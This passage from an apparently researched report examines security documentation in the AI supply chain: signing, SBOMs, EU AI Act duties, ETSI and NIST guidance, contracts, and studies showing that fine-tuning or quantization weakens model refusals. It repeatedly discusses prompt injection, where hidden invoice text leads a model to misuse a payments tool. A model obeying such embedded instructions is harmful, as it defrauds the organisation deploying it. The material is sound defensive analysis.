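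The objection to vagueness is the strongest of these. CISA's general list creates no legal requirements either, but its fields have definite answers, whereas nobody has settled which controls belong under "security controls" or how to describe them so that customers understand. Friedman and Leiserson would start with fields that are practical now, including a model's name, version, identifiers, hash, licence, supplier, origin and lineage. They would add links to model cards and evaluation reports, and leave out controls and guardrails until people agree on a vocabulary for them.

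This would produce records that companies could exchange, but it would leave out most of what distinguishes a security baseline from an inventory. Friedman and Leiserson also acknowledge that a bill of materials describes what a system consists of and can't fully capture how it behaves at a given moment. A complete list of the insurer's components would include the invoice reader, the model and the payments tool, but it wouldn't show whether a hidden line in an invoice could make the model misuse the tool.

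### Signing the model's files

The hash in an SBOM lets a recipient check that it has the right file, provided that nobody has tampered with the SBOM. A cryptographic signature deals with that problem. Signing a model takes three steps:

1. **Hash the files.** The provider runs every file through a hash function. These include the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. A common function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however large the file is, and changing a single weight produces a completely different result. The provider puts the file names and hashes in a list.
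2. **Sign the hash.** The provider has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It hashes the list, uses the private key to compute a signature from that hash, and publishes the list and signature with the files.
3. **Verify on receipt.** The recipient uses the public key to check the signature against the list. It then hashes each file it received and compares the results with the list. If a hash differs, or a file is missing or extra, it shouldn't load the model.

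Let *L* be the list and *H* the hash function. The provider publishes *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*L*)), and the recipient checks that Verify(public key, *H*(*L*), *s*) is true. An attacker can't feasibly alter a file while keeping its hash, or produce a valid signature for a different list without the private key. The recipient has to get the public key from somewhere it trusts, because an attacker who controls the download site could otherwise replace the files, the list, the signature and the key.

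*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and verifying them before the next stage of development. Different teams often handle different stages and store the model in between. If storage permissions are poor or signing is inadequate, a malicious insider could alter the weights and compromise many downstream applications without anyone noticing. A provider that signed only the final release could end up signing the insider's changes too.

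A valid signature shows that someone with the provider's private key signed these exact files and that nobody has changed them since. Neither signing nor verifying involves running the model, so a valid signature isn't evidence that the model resists attacks such as hidden instructions. An attacker could also supply an older release with a known weakness and a valid signature, so the recipient should check the version too.

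If the platform provider compresses the weights, the model provider's signature no longer matches the file. The platform provider can sign the compressed copy, but that signature only shows where the copy came from, not whether the original test results still apply.

Signing becomes more useful when the provider includes the hash of the tested file in its system card. A recipient that downloads the model can then confirm that the published attack success rates apply to its copy. An SBOM's author can sign it too. According to CISA, the signature assures recipients that the SBOM is unchanged since its author created it, but they need other methods to check whether it is accurate and complete.

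### A sample record

Suppose a fictional company called Northlake releases Heron Office 2.1, a downloadable model for office work. Part of its record, in the style of CycloneDX 1.7, might look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Heron Office",
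      "version": "2.1",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Northlake" },
      "hashes": [
        {
          "alg": "SHA-256",
          "content": "3f9a1c7e80b24d56e1c07f935a6d28b4c94e0f127db3865a06fe91c8b25d74a3"
        }
      ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "Heron Base",
            "version": "2.0"
          }
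        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [
            {
              "type": "prompt injection success after 10 attempts",
              "value": "0.012"
            }
          ]
        },
        "considerations": {
          "technicalLimitations": [
            "Not tested on instructions hidden in scanned images"
          ]
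        }
      },
      "properties": [
        {
          "name": "northlake:injection-filter",
          "value": "not supplied with the weights"
        },
        {
          "name": "northlake:recipient-duty",
          "value": "a person must read the source document before approving a payment"
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Software that reads CycloneDX could find the model's name, version, hash and ancestor without help from Northlake. The attack success rate is in a general field for performance figures, under a name that Northlake chose. The record doesn't describe the attacker, tools or safeguards in the test, so Northlake would have to describe them in a linked system card.

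The last two entries may matter most to the insurer, because they record that it must supply its own filter and how its staff should approve payments. CycloneDX lets companies add such properties, and OWASP advises them to register their prefix. But another provider might name the same duty differently, so the insurer's software couldn't reliably collect these duties from all its suppliers.

### Baseline items and their carriers

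The table compares these carriers on the items that a baseline needs. In the last column, "none" means CycloneDX and SPDX have no dedicated AI field with an agreed meaning for the item, although a provider could enter it as free text or under a name it chooses. For the manifest, the table shows what the Cloud Security Alliance asks for.

| Baseline item | System card or developer documentation | Model Security Manifest | SBOM for AI | Signature | Standard machine-readable field |
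|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, version and producer | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Confirms who signed | Yes |
| Integrity of the files | Can list the hashes | Not specified | Yes, through the hash | Yes | Yes |
| Lineage | Often | Not specified | In the description or as a dependency | No | Yes |
| Safeguards and who gets them | Yes | Controls, but not who gets them | Controls, in free text | No | **None** |
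| Attack success rates | Yes | Possibly, as performance baselines | Yes, as security metrics | No | Only a general field for metrics |
| Conditions of the attack tests | Yes | Not specified | No element | No | **None** |
| Known weaknesses | Yes | Gaps in the provider's practices | In the description, with links to vulnerability databases | No | Only for catalogued vulnerabilities |
| Attacks not tested | If the provider includes them | Not specified | Only as a limitation, in free text | No | **None** |
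| Required settings | Yes | In separate guidance | No element | No | **None** |
| Security duties left to the recipient | Yes | In separate guidance | No element | No | **None** |
| Data retention | Yes | Not specified | Possibly through a link, under system data usage | No | **None** |
| Fallback models | Yes | Not specified | As components, but not when they answer | No | Only as components |

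## What laws, standards and contracts require providers to pass on

The G7's elements are voluntary, so a model provider can leave out attack test results, required settings and the recipient's duties unless a law, a contract or a standard it has agreed to follow requires it to include them. The EU's AI Act has the broadest legal duty to inform downstream companies, but lawmakers wrote that duty mainly to help those companies integrate a model, and it barely covers security.

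### Article 53 and Annex XII

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many, so the rules cover practically any language model the insurer would consider.

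Under paragraph 1(b) of the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to integrate its model into an AI system. The documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII.

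If the insurer operates in the EU, it qualifies as one of these companies because it builds its own assistant and puts it into service under its own name. If it bought a finished assistant instead, the vendor would have the right to the documentation. The platform provider seems to have this right only if it also integrates the model into its own system.

*Annex XII*, in the copy hosted by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, has 11 items. The table combines the two that cover the format of inputs and outputs.

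| Annex XII item | What the insurer could learn about security |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of system | Whether the provider had anything like claims handling in mind |
| Acceptable use policies | What the insurer mustn't do with the model |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Roughly how old the model is |
| Interaction with outside hardware or software | That the model can use tools, but not how safely |
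| Versions of relevant software | Which software to check for known flaws |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Very little |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | That the model accepts images, so a scanned invoice could carry hidden instructions |
| Licence | Whether the insurer may modify the model |
| Technical means required for integration, such as instructions for use | Possibly some settings or safeguards |
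| Type, origin and curation of the training, testing and validation data | Whether strangers might have been able to plant material in it |

None of these items is a security test result, a known weakness or a safeguard that the recipient has to supply. Lawmakers did consider test results, because Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to keep separate documentation for regulators that expressly includes the testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. Regulators can therefore request results that the insurer, which has to deal with the attacks, has no express right to see.

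### Whether the broader wording fills the gap

One possible route is "instructions for use", which the Act defines as information about an AI system's intended purpose and proper use. A provider could hardly explain the proper use of a model in a payments system without mentioning human approval. However, Annex XII mentions instructions only as an example of the technical means required for integration. An injection filter helps protect the insurer's system from attack but is not needed to integrate the model, so the provider may not have to mention it.

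Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to state the level of cybersecurity that its provider tested and any known circumstances that could affect that level, but Annex XII has no such wording.

The duty to explain limitations is a better argument for disclosure. A tendency to follow one in ten hidden instructions is surely a limitation, and Annex XII sets only a minimum. A provider could reply that a single sentence warning about untrusted text gives recipients a good understanding. It could also withhold details as trade secrets, which Article 53 protects. The most likely reading is that a provider has to disclose a serious weakness it knows about, but can leave out the success rates and test conditions that the insurer needs to decide how to respond.

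Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this, as the European Commission acknowledges in its guidance. The Commission's summary of the documentation for downstream companies closely follows Annex XII and doesn't mention security.

The other half of the duty is to enable recipients to meet their own obligations, so its scope depends on what those obligations are. A company that provides a high-risk system will have to make it resilient to attacks such as data poisoning, which it can hardly do without help from the model provider. These requirements, which were postponed in July 2026, apply from December 2027 for most uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not ordinary claims handling. The insurer might therefore be entitled to more security information for a pricing tool that outsiders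 can't access than for an assistant that reads invoices they send in.

A downstream company could try to rely on its obligations under other laws, such as the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance. A recital (explanatory note) to the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to downstream companies' obligations "under this or other regulations". However, Article 53 itself mentions only obligations under the AI Act, and a recital can help interpret a law but can't add a duty to it.

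### The Code of Practice

Providers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, in which checkboxes show whether each field is meant for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. Providers that sign the code should give downstream companies the fields marked for them without waiting for a request, while the authorities have to ask for theirs.

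Downstream companies get the names of the provider and the model, the release dates, any earlier models it was derived from, the general architecture, a size range, and the types of input and output. They also get the licence type, acceptable use policy, intended uses, integration requirements, and basic information about the data. This list adds the earlier models to what Annex XII requires, but it adds nothing about attacks.

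Some of the fields reserved for authorities would be useful to the insurer. One is evidence that the model is authentic, such as a hash for a downloadable model or the web address of a hosted service. Authorities can request the hash, but the code gives a company downloading the model no right to it. Authorities can also learn about the main choices and assumptions behind the training process and how the provider looked for unsuitable data sources.

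The form has no field for security test results, even for the authorities. Providers of the most advanced models must document their adversarial testing under a different chapter of the code.

A provider could use two of the form's fields for security. The field on technical means of integration could include required settings, although its recommended length is only 100 words. Another field lets the provider list, in up to 300 words, the kinds of systems that the model should not be integrated into. For example, the provider could rule out systems that read strangers' documents and release payments without human approval. But it can choose to list suitable systems instead, which would probably be better for sales but less useful to the insurer.

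The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* requires signatories to publish contact details for information requests. When a downstream company makes a request, signatories must supply the additional information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. They must do so within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request except in exceptional circumstances.

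This commitment is more useful than the form because the information must be relevant to integrating the model into that company's own system. The insurer could ask whether the provider tested instructions hidden in scanned documents, how often those instructions worked and which filters were running. A provider that never ran such a test could say so, because the code requires it to supply information, not to carry out new tests. It could also refuse to share trade secrets, but it would have trouble claiming that the absence of a test was a trade secret.

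According to the European Commission, anyone who receives information from the form must respect its confidentiality and protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures. The insurer would be wise to get the provider's permission before giving it to an outside security tester or a customer. The code encourages providers to consider publishing the information, which would remove this restriction.

### Models and companies outside the duty

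Providers of open-source models don't have to supply the Annex XII documentation if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A model that anyone can download still doesn't qualify if its licence is restrictive.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, 100 times the guideline for a general-purpose model.

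The European Commission justifies the exemption by arguing that open-source models already provide transparency. These providers still have to publish a summary of their training data, because the weights don't reveal it. The weights don't reveal the provider's security tests either. The insurer can run its own tests, but it won't learn which attacks the provider tried or what the provider found. The insurer also has more security work to do with such a model, because it has to supply its own filters and monitoring, yet it has fewer rights to information.

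Companies that modify someone else's model are mostly outside the duty too. The Commission treats them as providers only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guideline, that means the change used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original took 6 × 10^24 operations, a platform provider could use almost 2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning without normally acquiring the duty. Even above the threshold, it has to document only its own modification. A platform provider that compresses or fine-tunes the insurer's model will therefore rarely have an Article 53 duty to tell the insurer about the change, though a contract can require it.

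The last gap ends on 2 August 2027, the deadline for providers to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a release with a new name may still have the 2027 deadline. Outsiders might not be able to tell whether it does, because the answer can depend on unpublished details of the training.

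### Who can enforce it

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it delegates this work to its AI Office (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). National authorities can ask the Commission to act. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

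The AI Office can request information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). However, the European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reports that the procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines have been in force since 10 August.

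The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that they show the office expects providers to have their documentation ready.

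Downstream companies can also complain to the European Commission. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires a company to identify itself, show why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give enough detail to assess the alleged breach. The Commission treats complaints confidentially.

The insurer would have a clear case if the provider refused to supply any documentation. If the provider supplied everything listed in Annex XII but left out attack results, the insurer would first have to persuade the Commission that "limitations" includes those results.

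### ETSI's baseline standard

The European standards body ETSI pays much more attention to security. Its European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has security provisions for each stage of an AI system's life. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. A company doesn't have to follow the standard unless a law or contract requires it, but one that claims to conform must meet every applicable provision that uses the word "shall". Provisions with "should" are recommendations.

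ETSI calls those who create or adapt models and systems "developers", and those who deploy and maintain them "system operators". In the running example, the model provider is a developer, the insurer is a system operator, and the insurer's claims handlers are "end-users".

These are the provisions under which a developer gives an operator information, or keeps records that an operator might want:

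| Provision | What the developer does | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-2 | Tells operators about AI security threats it can't resolve | Shall |
| 5.1.3-2 | Describes those risks in detail, with their potential impacts and recommended actions | Should |
| 5.2.4-1 | Documents the system's design and maintenance plans | Shall |
| 5.2.4-1 | Makes that documentation available to operators | Should |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Includes data sources, scope, limitations, guardrails, retention time, review frequency and potential failure modes | Should |
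| 5.2.4-1.2 | Releases hashes for model components that others receive | Shall |
| 5.2.4-2 | Documents where public training data came from and how it used the data | Shall, but with no duty to share the record |
| 5.2.4-3 | Logs changes to system prompts and other configuration | Should; it "can" share the log |
| 5.2.5-2 | Supports the operator's tests before deployment | Shall, but the operator has the duty to test |
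| 5.2.5-3 | Shares its own test findings to inform the operator's tests | Should |
| 5.3.1-1 | Tells operators how it uses, accesses and stores end-users' data | Shall, if it is a separate company |
| 5.3.1-2 | Supplies all the information operators need to guide end-users | Shall, if it is a separate company |
| 5.4.1-1 | Provides security updates where possible and notifies operators | Shall |
| 5.4.1-3 | Helps operators evaluate model changes, for example through early access | Should |

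Provision 5.1.3-2 matters most to the insurer because it covers threats that developers can't resolve, such as prompt injection. A model provider that follows the standard therefore has to tell the insurer about prompt injection. But the standard only recommends giving details and sharing test results. A provider could conform by warning that the model sometimes follows hidden instructions, without saying how often.

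The insurer might get more by combining two mandatory provisions. Under 5.3.1-2.1, operators must explain a system's limitations and potential failure modes to end-users. Under 5.3.1-2, a separate developer must give operators "all necessary information" to help them guide those users. The insurer can't warn its claims handlers about failure modes it doesn't know about, so the developer arguably has to disclose them, even though 5.2.4-1.1 only recommends including them in the documentation. This reading is reasonable, but a developer could point out that ETSI is unlikely to have made the same disclosure both optional and mandatory.

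ETSI also requires developers to release the hash that the Code of Practice reserves for authorities, although this mainly helps companies that download the model.

ETSI also requires operators to assess any external provider they work with and to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. If they choose a poorly documented model, they must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add safeguards. The insurer therefore has good reason to prefer a provider that follows the standard's recommendations as well as its requirements. But if every suitable provider omits the same results, the insurer has to do the extra work whichever one it chooses.

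ETSI also counts companies that deploy AI for others under contract, such as the platform provider, as system operators, so the developer might inform the platform provider and consider its duty done. ETSI requires operators to pass unresolved threats on to end-users, but has no specific provision for one operator to inform another. The insurer should make sure that the platform provider's contract covers this.

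### NIST's guidance for software producers

In the United States, NIST published SP 800-218A in July 2024. It adapts to generative AI the agency's Secure Software Development Framework, a general set of practices for software producers. It addresses producers of AI models, producers of systems that use those models, and organisations that acquire those systems. These groups roughly correspond to model providers, application providers and customers. A platform provider could be a system producer or an acquirer, depending on what it does with the model.

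The guidance is voluntary, and NIST labels its AI-specific additions as recommendations, considerations or notes. It therefore has no equivalent of ETSI's "shall". The general framework does include several practices that inform the next company:

- giving acquirers the means to verify a release's integrity, which for AI includes hashes or signatures for the model;
- sharing records of where the components came from;
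- documenting security settings for the people who administer the software;
- having a policy for receiving and disclosing reports of vulnerabilities.

NIST's testing practice, by contrast, is mainly meant to help producers find and fix problems before release. It calls for them to design tests, run them and document the results, but a model producer could follow it closely and keep the results to itself.

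Under the framework, organisations should also tell the suppliers of their commercial software components what security they require. A system producer could use this to ask for a model provider's injection results before signing a contract, when it has more leverage than it will once its product depends on the model.

In December 2025, NIST published drafts of version 1.2 of the general framework and of a profile that applies its separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The profile mainly helps an organisation manage its own AI risks, so it is more useful for deciding what to ask a supplier than for making the supplier answer.

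### Other laws in the EU and the United States

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act creates a security duty towards downstream companies. Manufacturers of hardware and software products must give users security instructions and information about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks. If a product is meant for integration into other products, they must also give the integrator the information it needs to meet the law's security requirements. This requirement is closer to a security baseline than anything in Annex XII. Under the law as adopted in 2024, the main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

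It is less clear how much this will help companies that build on AI models. The law may well cover a downloadable software package that contains a model, but it is less certain to cover weights on their own, because it defines software as computer code. It will usually not cover a model that companies reach only through a hosted interface, unless the model is part of the remote processing that a covered product depends on. It also does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

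California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must also publish a report with each new model that covers its intended uses and any restrictions on them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and incident reports to the state. Neither law gives downstream companies a right to security information beyond what developers publish.

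Both laws also deal mainly with catastrophic risks. California defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that occasionally helps someone defraud an insurer of £5,000 falls well below that threshold.

### What contracts can add

A contract can cover what the law leaves out if the other side agrees. Under control STA-11 of the AI Controls Matrix, service agreements must include terms on ten subjects: the scope of the service, information security (including shared responsibilities), change management, logging and monitoring, incidents, audit rights, termination, interoperability, data privacy and operational resilience. The Cloud Security Alliance adds suggestions for model providers, and the last column of this table shows how the insurer could make some of them more useful.

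| Subject | Suggestions for model providers | What the insurer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Capabilities, limitations, and intended and prohibited uses | A statement on whether the provider supports reading strangers' documents in a system that can prepare payments |
| Information security | Protecting weights from theft, testing interfaces and verifying updates | A list of the injection filters that run on its platform |
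| Change management | Notice of updates that affect performance, and a way to return to an earlier version | Notice when resistance to attacks gets worse, even if performance improves |
| Logging and monitoring | Terms on what to record, how long to keep it and who has access | Records of its own requests after a suspicious payment |
| Incidents | Handling adversarial attacks and prompt injection, and communicating about failures | A deadline for telling it about attacks on other customers that could also work on its assistant |

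The Alliance mentions prompt injection only as something to respond to. It suggests putting performance specifications and accuracy metrics in the contract, but doesn't suggest a measure of how well the model resists attacks. The security terms also focus on threats to the provider's property, such as theft or copying of the model, while the insurer would probably care more about threats to its payments.

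In its guidance, the Alliance repeatedly tells companies to include the "STA-10" provisions, but the list of contract terms is in STA-11. STA-10 covers periodic reviews of supply chain risk. This small mistake could confuse anyone drafting a contract from the guidance.

The provider's standard terms are likely to contain much less. In their terms for business customers in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic promised not to train on customers' content by default, and both offered data processing agreements with measures to protect personal data. Otherwise, they largely supplied their services "as is" and didn't commit to a maximum attack success rate or to supplying a particular injection filter. The insurer can find answers to many of its questions about medical reports and bank details in terms like these, but not to its questions about invoices.

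A provider cannot honestly guarantee that every attack will fail, but it could make narrower promises about things it controls. It could promise that its published results are accurate for the named version, that the listed filters are running on the insurer's service, and that it will report any later test with substantially worse results. The insurer could prove a breach of any of these promises without showing that the provider should have stopped a particular attack.

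Under the Cloud Security Alliance's STA-14, when an application provider imposes security requirements on a model provider, the model provider should include the same requirements in its contracts with its own suppliers. If the insurer required checks for planted training data, the model provider would have to require them from the companies that sell it data. This works only if the insurer can get the requirement into a contract. STA-11's phrase "mutually-agreed" means little to a customer that must accept the standard terms or go elsewhere.

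If the insurer buys access through the platform provider, it may not have a contract with the model provider. In that case, it generally can't enforce promises the model provider made to the platform provider, unless their contracts give it that right. The insurer should ask the platform provider to make the same promises in its own contract. The platform provider may refuse to guarantee another company's model, but it can at least agree to forward the model provider's security notices and to state which filters it runs itself.

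## Which security properties survive modification and re-hosting

A platform provider can forward every security notice from the model provider and still serve a model that those notices no longer describe. The insurer's platform provider might fine-tune the model on old claims files, compress it to run on cheaper machines, serve it with different software, and connect it to tools and a memory. The model provider ran its tests before these changes. Whether the results still apply depends on what changed and on whether the protection was in the model or in the service around it.

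### What travels with the weights

A company that downloads an open-weight model gets whatever training put into the weights, including the model's knowledge, its tendency to refuse harmful requests, its resistance to hidden instructions, and any flaws planted through the training data.

A company that re-hosts a model loses the filters, logs and account monitoring that the original service ran around it, even if the model's parameters are unchanged. The company can buy or build another filter, but it can't easily replace account monitoring, which depends on seeing many customers' traffic.

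The effect on trained behaviour is less certain, and researchers have had to measure it. Most of their experiments count how often a model refuses harmful requests, whereas the insurer most needs to know how well it resists hidden instructions. Both are trained behaviours, so a change that weakens one could plausibly weaken the other, but the insurer can't use a figure for one to estimate the other.

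### Fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful.

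| Model | Training data | Before | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Adding examples of refusals to the training data restored part of the lost safety. Mixing 500 of them into Alpaca cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%, and 1,000 did no better. Fine-tuning consistently did more damage in some categories, including fraud and malware, so an insurer that looked only at the average could miss the category it cares about most.

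Those models are now old. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues repeated the exercise with Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They used versions of the same two datasets that contained no safety-related questions and ran each fine-tuning job five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data and tested the copies on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more of these requests than the originals had.

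Fraser and colleagues trained copies of Llama for four passes on Dolly, changing only the random seed. One copy fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another fulfilled 82%. A platform provider that retrains the insurer's model every quarter therefore can't rely on last quarter's test, even if it uses the same data and settings.

To find the cause, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the training questions. Safety fell far less, and with the Dolly questions it improved after the first pass. The main cause therefore seems to be the new content or format of the answers rather than the fine-tuning process itself. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations from other research, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the parameters, which would make it easy to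 overwrite.

More recent work suggests that ordinary data may do less harm than the 2023 results implied. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports comparatively modest damage from such data in experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The damage was much greater when training taught a model to answer harmless requests that it had tended to refuse. The model could then start answering harmful requests too, even though an automated filter had judged every training example harmless.

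An insurer could conceivably weaken its model's refusals by accident. Suppose the model tends to refuse questions about injuries or how fraudsters stage car accidents, so the insurer fine-tunes it on good answers that its own staff wrote to such questions. Nothing in the data is harmful, so a provider that screens fine-tuning data for harmful content would let it through. But the insurer would be training the model to stop refusing, and should check which other requests it no longer refuses.

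Ordinary quality checks may not reveal that fine-tuning has made a model less safe. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark for safety after harmless fine-tuning, found that models often followed prompts as well as before, or better, while harmful behaviour returned. A product team that tested only how well the model followed prompts could reasonably conclude that the fine-tuning had worked.

Some protections survive modification. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose data was filtered to remove dangerous biological material before the first stage of training, so they never learned much of it. These models resisted deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change their scores on the biological test, but it weakened two safeguards of the kind developers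 add later. The protection was incomplete, because attacks on the models' internal activations worked surprisingly well in one of the two test formats.

This result is encouraging for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, but it helps little against hidden instructions. A provider can leave a chemistry text out of the training data, but the model still has to be able to follow instructions, because the insurer is paying for that ability. Resistance to hidden instructions has to come from trained behaviour, which fine-tuning tends to weaken.

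### Compression

The usual way to compress a model is quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes nearly every parameter, and developers usually check that the model's answers are still good.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check is enough, using 51 combinations of six models and several compression formats. Copies in the GGUF format at 8, 6 or 5 bits did well, with refusal rates that moved by less than 3 percentage points. The 4-bit copies made with two other common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, did much worse. Of 11 such copies:

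- seven refused between 12 and 68 points fewer harmful requests, while the main quality score stayed within 2 points of the original or improved;
- two lost both quality and safety;
- two passed.

The worst result came from a GPTQ-quantized copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. A company that tested only quality would have approved it. An AI judge had labelled the answers, so Kadadekar had a second AI model relabel 11,470 of them. The second model agreed with the first about 90% of the time and confirmed all the dangerous cases.

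Neither the number of bits nor the name of the method is a reliable guide. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared four versions of Qwen3-4B, with 300 requests for each measure:

| Version | Harmful requests fulfilled | Deceptive requests fulfilled | Ordinary instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 14.7% | 42.7% | 83.3% |
| 8-bit | 13.3% | 47.0% | 80.3% |
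| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% | 77.7% |
| Simple 4-bit | 19.0% | 53.7% | 82.3% |

Here AWQ left refusal intact, but the simple 4-bit version got worse at refusing. The rise from 14.7% to 19.0% is only 13 more answers out of 300, which could be chance. The 11-point rise for deceptive requests is harder to attribute to chance. This version still followed ordinary instructions almost as well as the original, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the change.

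Agnihotri and colleagues also tested a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters. At 4 bits, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 57% to 78%. But the share of its answers that the researchers counted as incoherent because of heavy repetition also rose, from 3% to 42%. The 78% probably includes some answers too repetitive to be useful, so it may overstate the loss of safety.

Other research has found similar irregularities. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that compression can either strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse, and that moderate 4-bit compression has sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. The largest models in Kadadekar's study had about 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well these results apply to the much larger models that many companies use.

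VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* is a compressed copy of a 2.8-trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. VESSL AI says it did the quantization and evaluation itself, and it reproduces Moonshot AI's original model card on the same page. The labelling is clear, but a hurried reader could still mistake a figure from the original card for a result from the compressed copy.

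### Another host

Services that run identical weights can behave differently depending on the host. Besides compressing the model, a host chooses the software that runs it, the settings that control how random its answers are, and the chat template. The template uses markers to separate the user's words from standing instructions and tool results.

In August 2025, Willison discussed an open-weight model whose performance varied between hosts, and concluded that knowing how a host had compressed a model might not be enough to predict how well it would work. Tool use was especially vulnerable, because a model learns specific conventions for calling tools and hosts don't always reproduce them. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, describes such a problem with Kimi K2 and recommends using copies of the model with corrected chat templates.

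Moonshot AI now publishes accuracy tests for other hosts of its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* gives the scores of Moonshot's own service on several benchmarks, so that users can check whether another host comes close. A faulty template could also weaken security, since the model relies on the template's markers to tell an invoice's text from the insurer's instructions. The insurer would have to test for that separately, because a good score on a mathematics exam wouldn't reveal it.

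**How an equality test works.** Users can also check whether a host is serving the stated model at all. They can't simply ask the same question twice and compare the answers, because a model chooses its words partly at random and even a faithful service will vary. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared collections of answers:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. For each one, collect about ten answers from the reference model, such as the official weights on a trusted machine, and ten from the service, with the same settings.
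2. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same character. Let *S* be the average count.
3. Calculate the distance *D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(service, service) − 2 × *S*(reference, service).
4. Pool the answers, divide them at random into two groups, and recalculate *D*. Repeat this many times. If the real *D* is larger than 99% of these values, conclude that the service differs from the reference.

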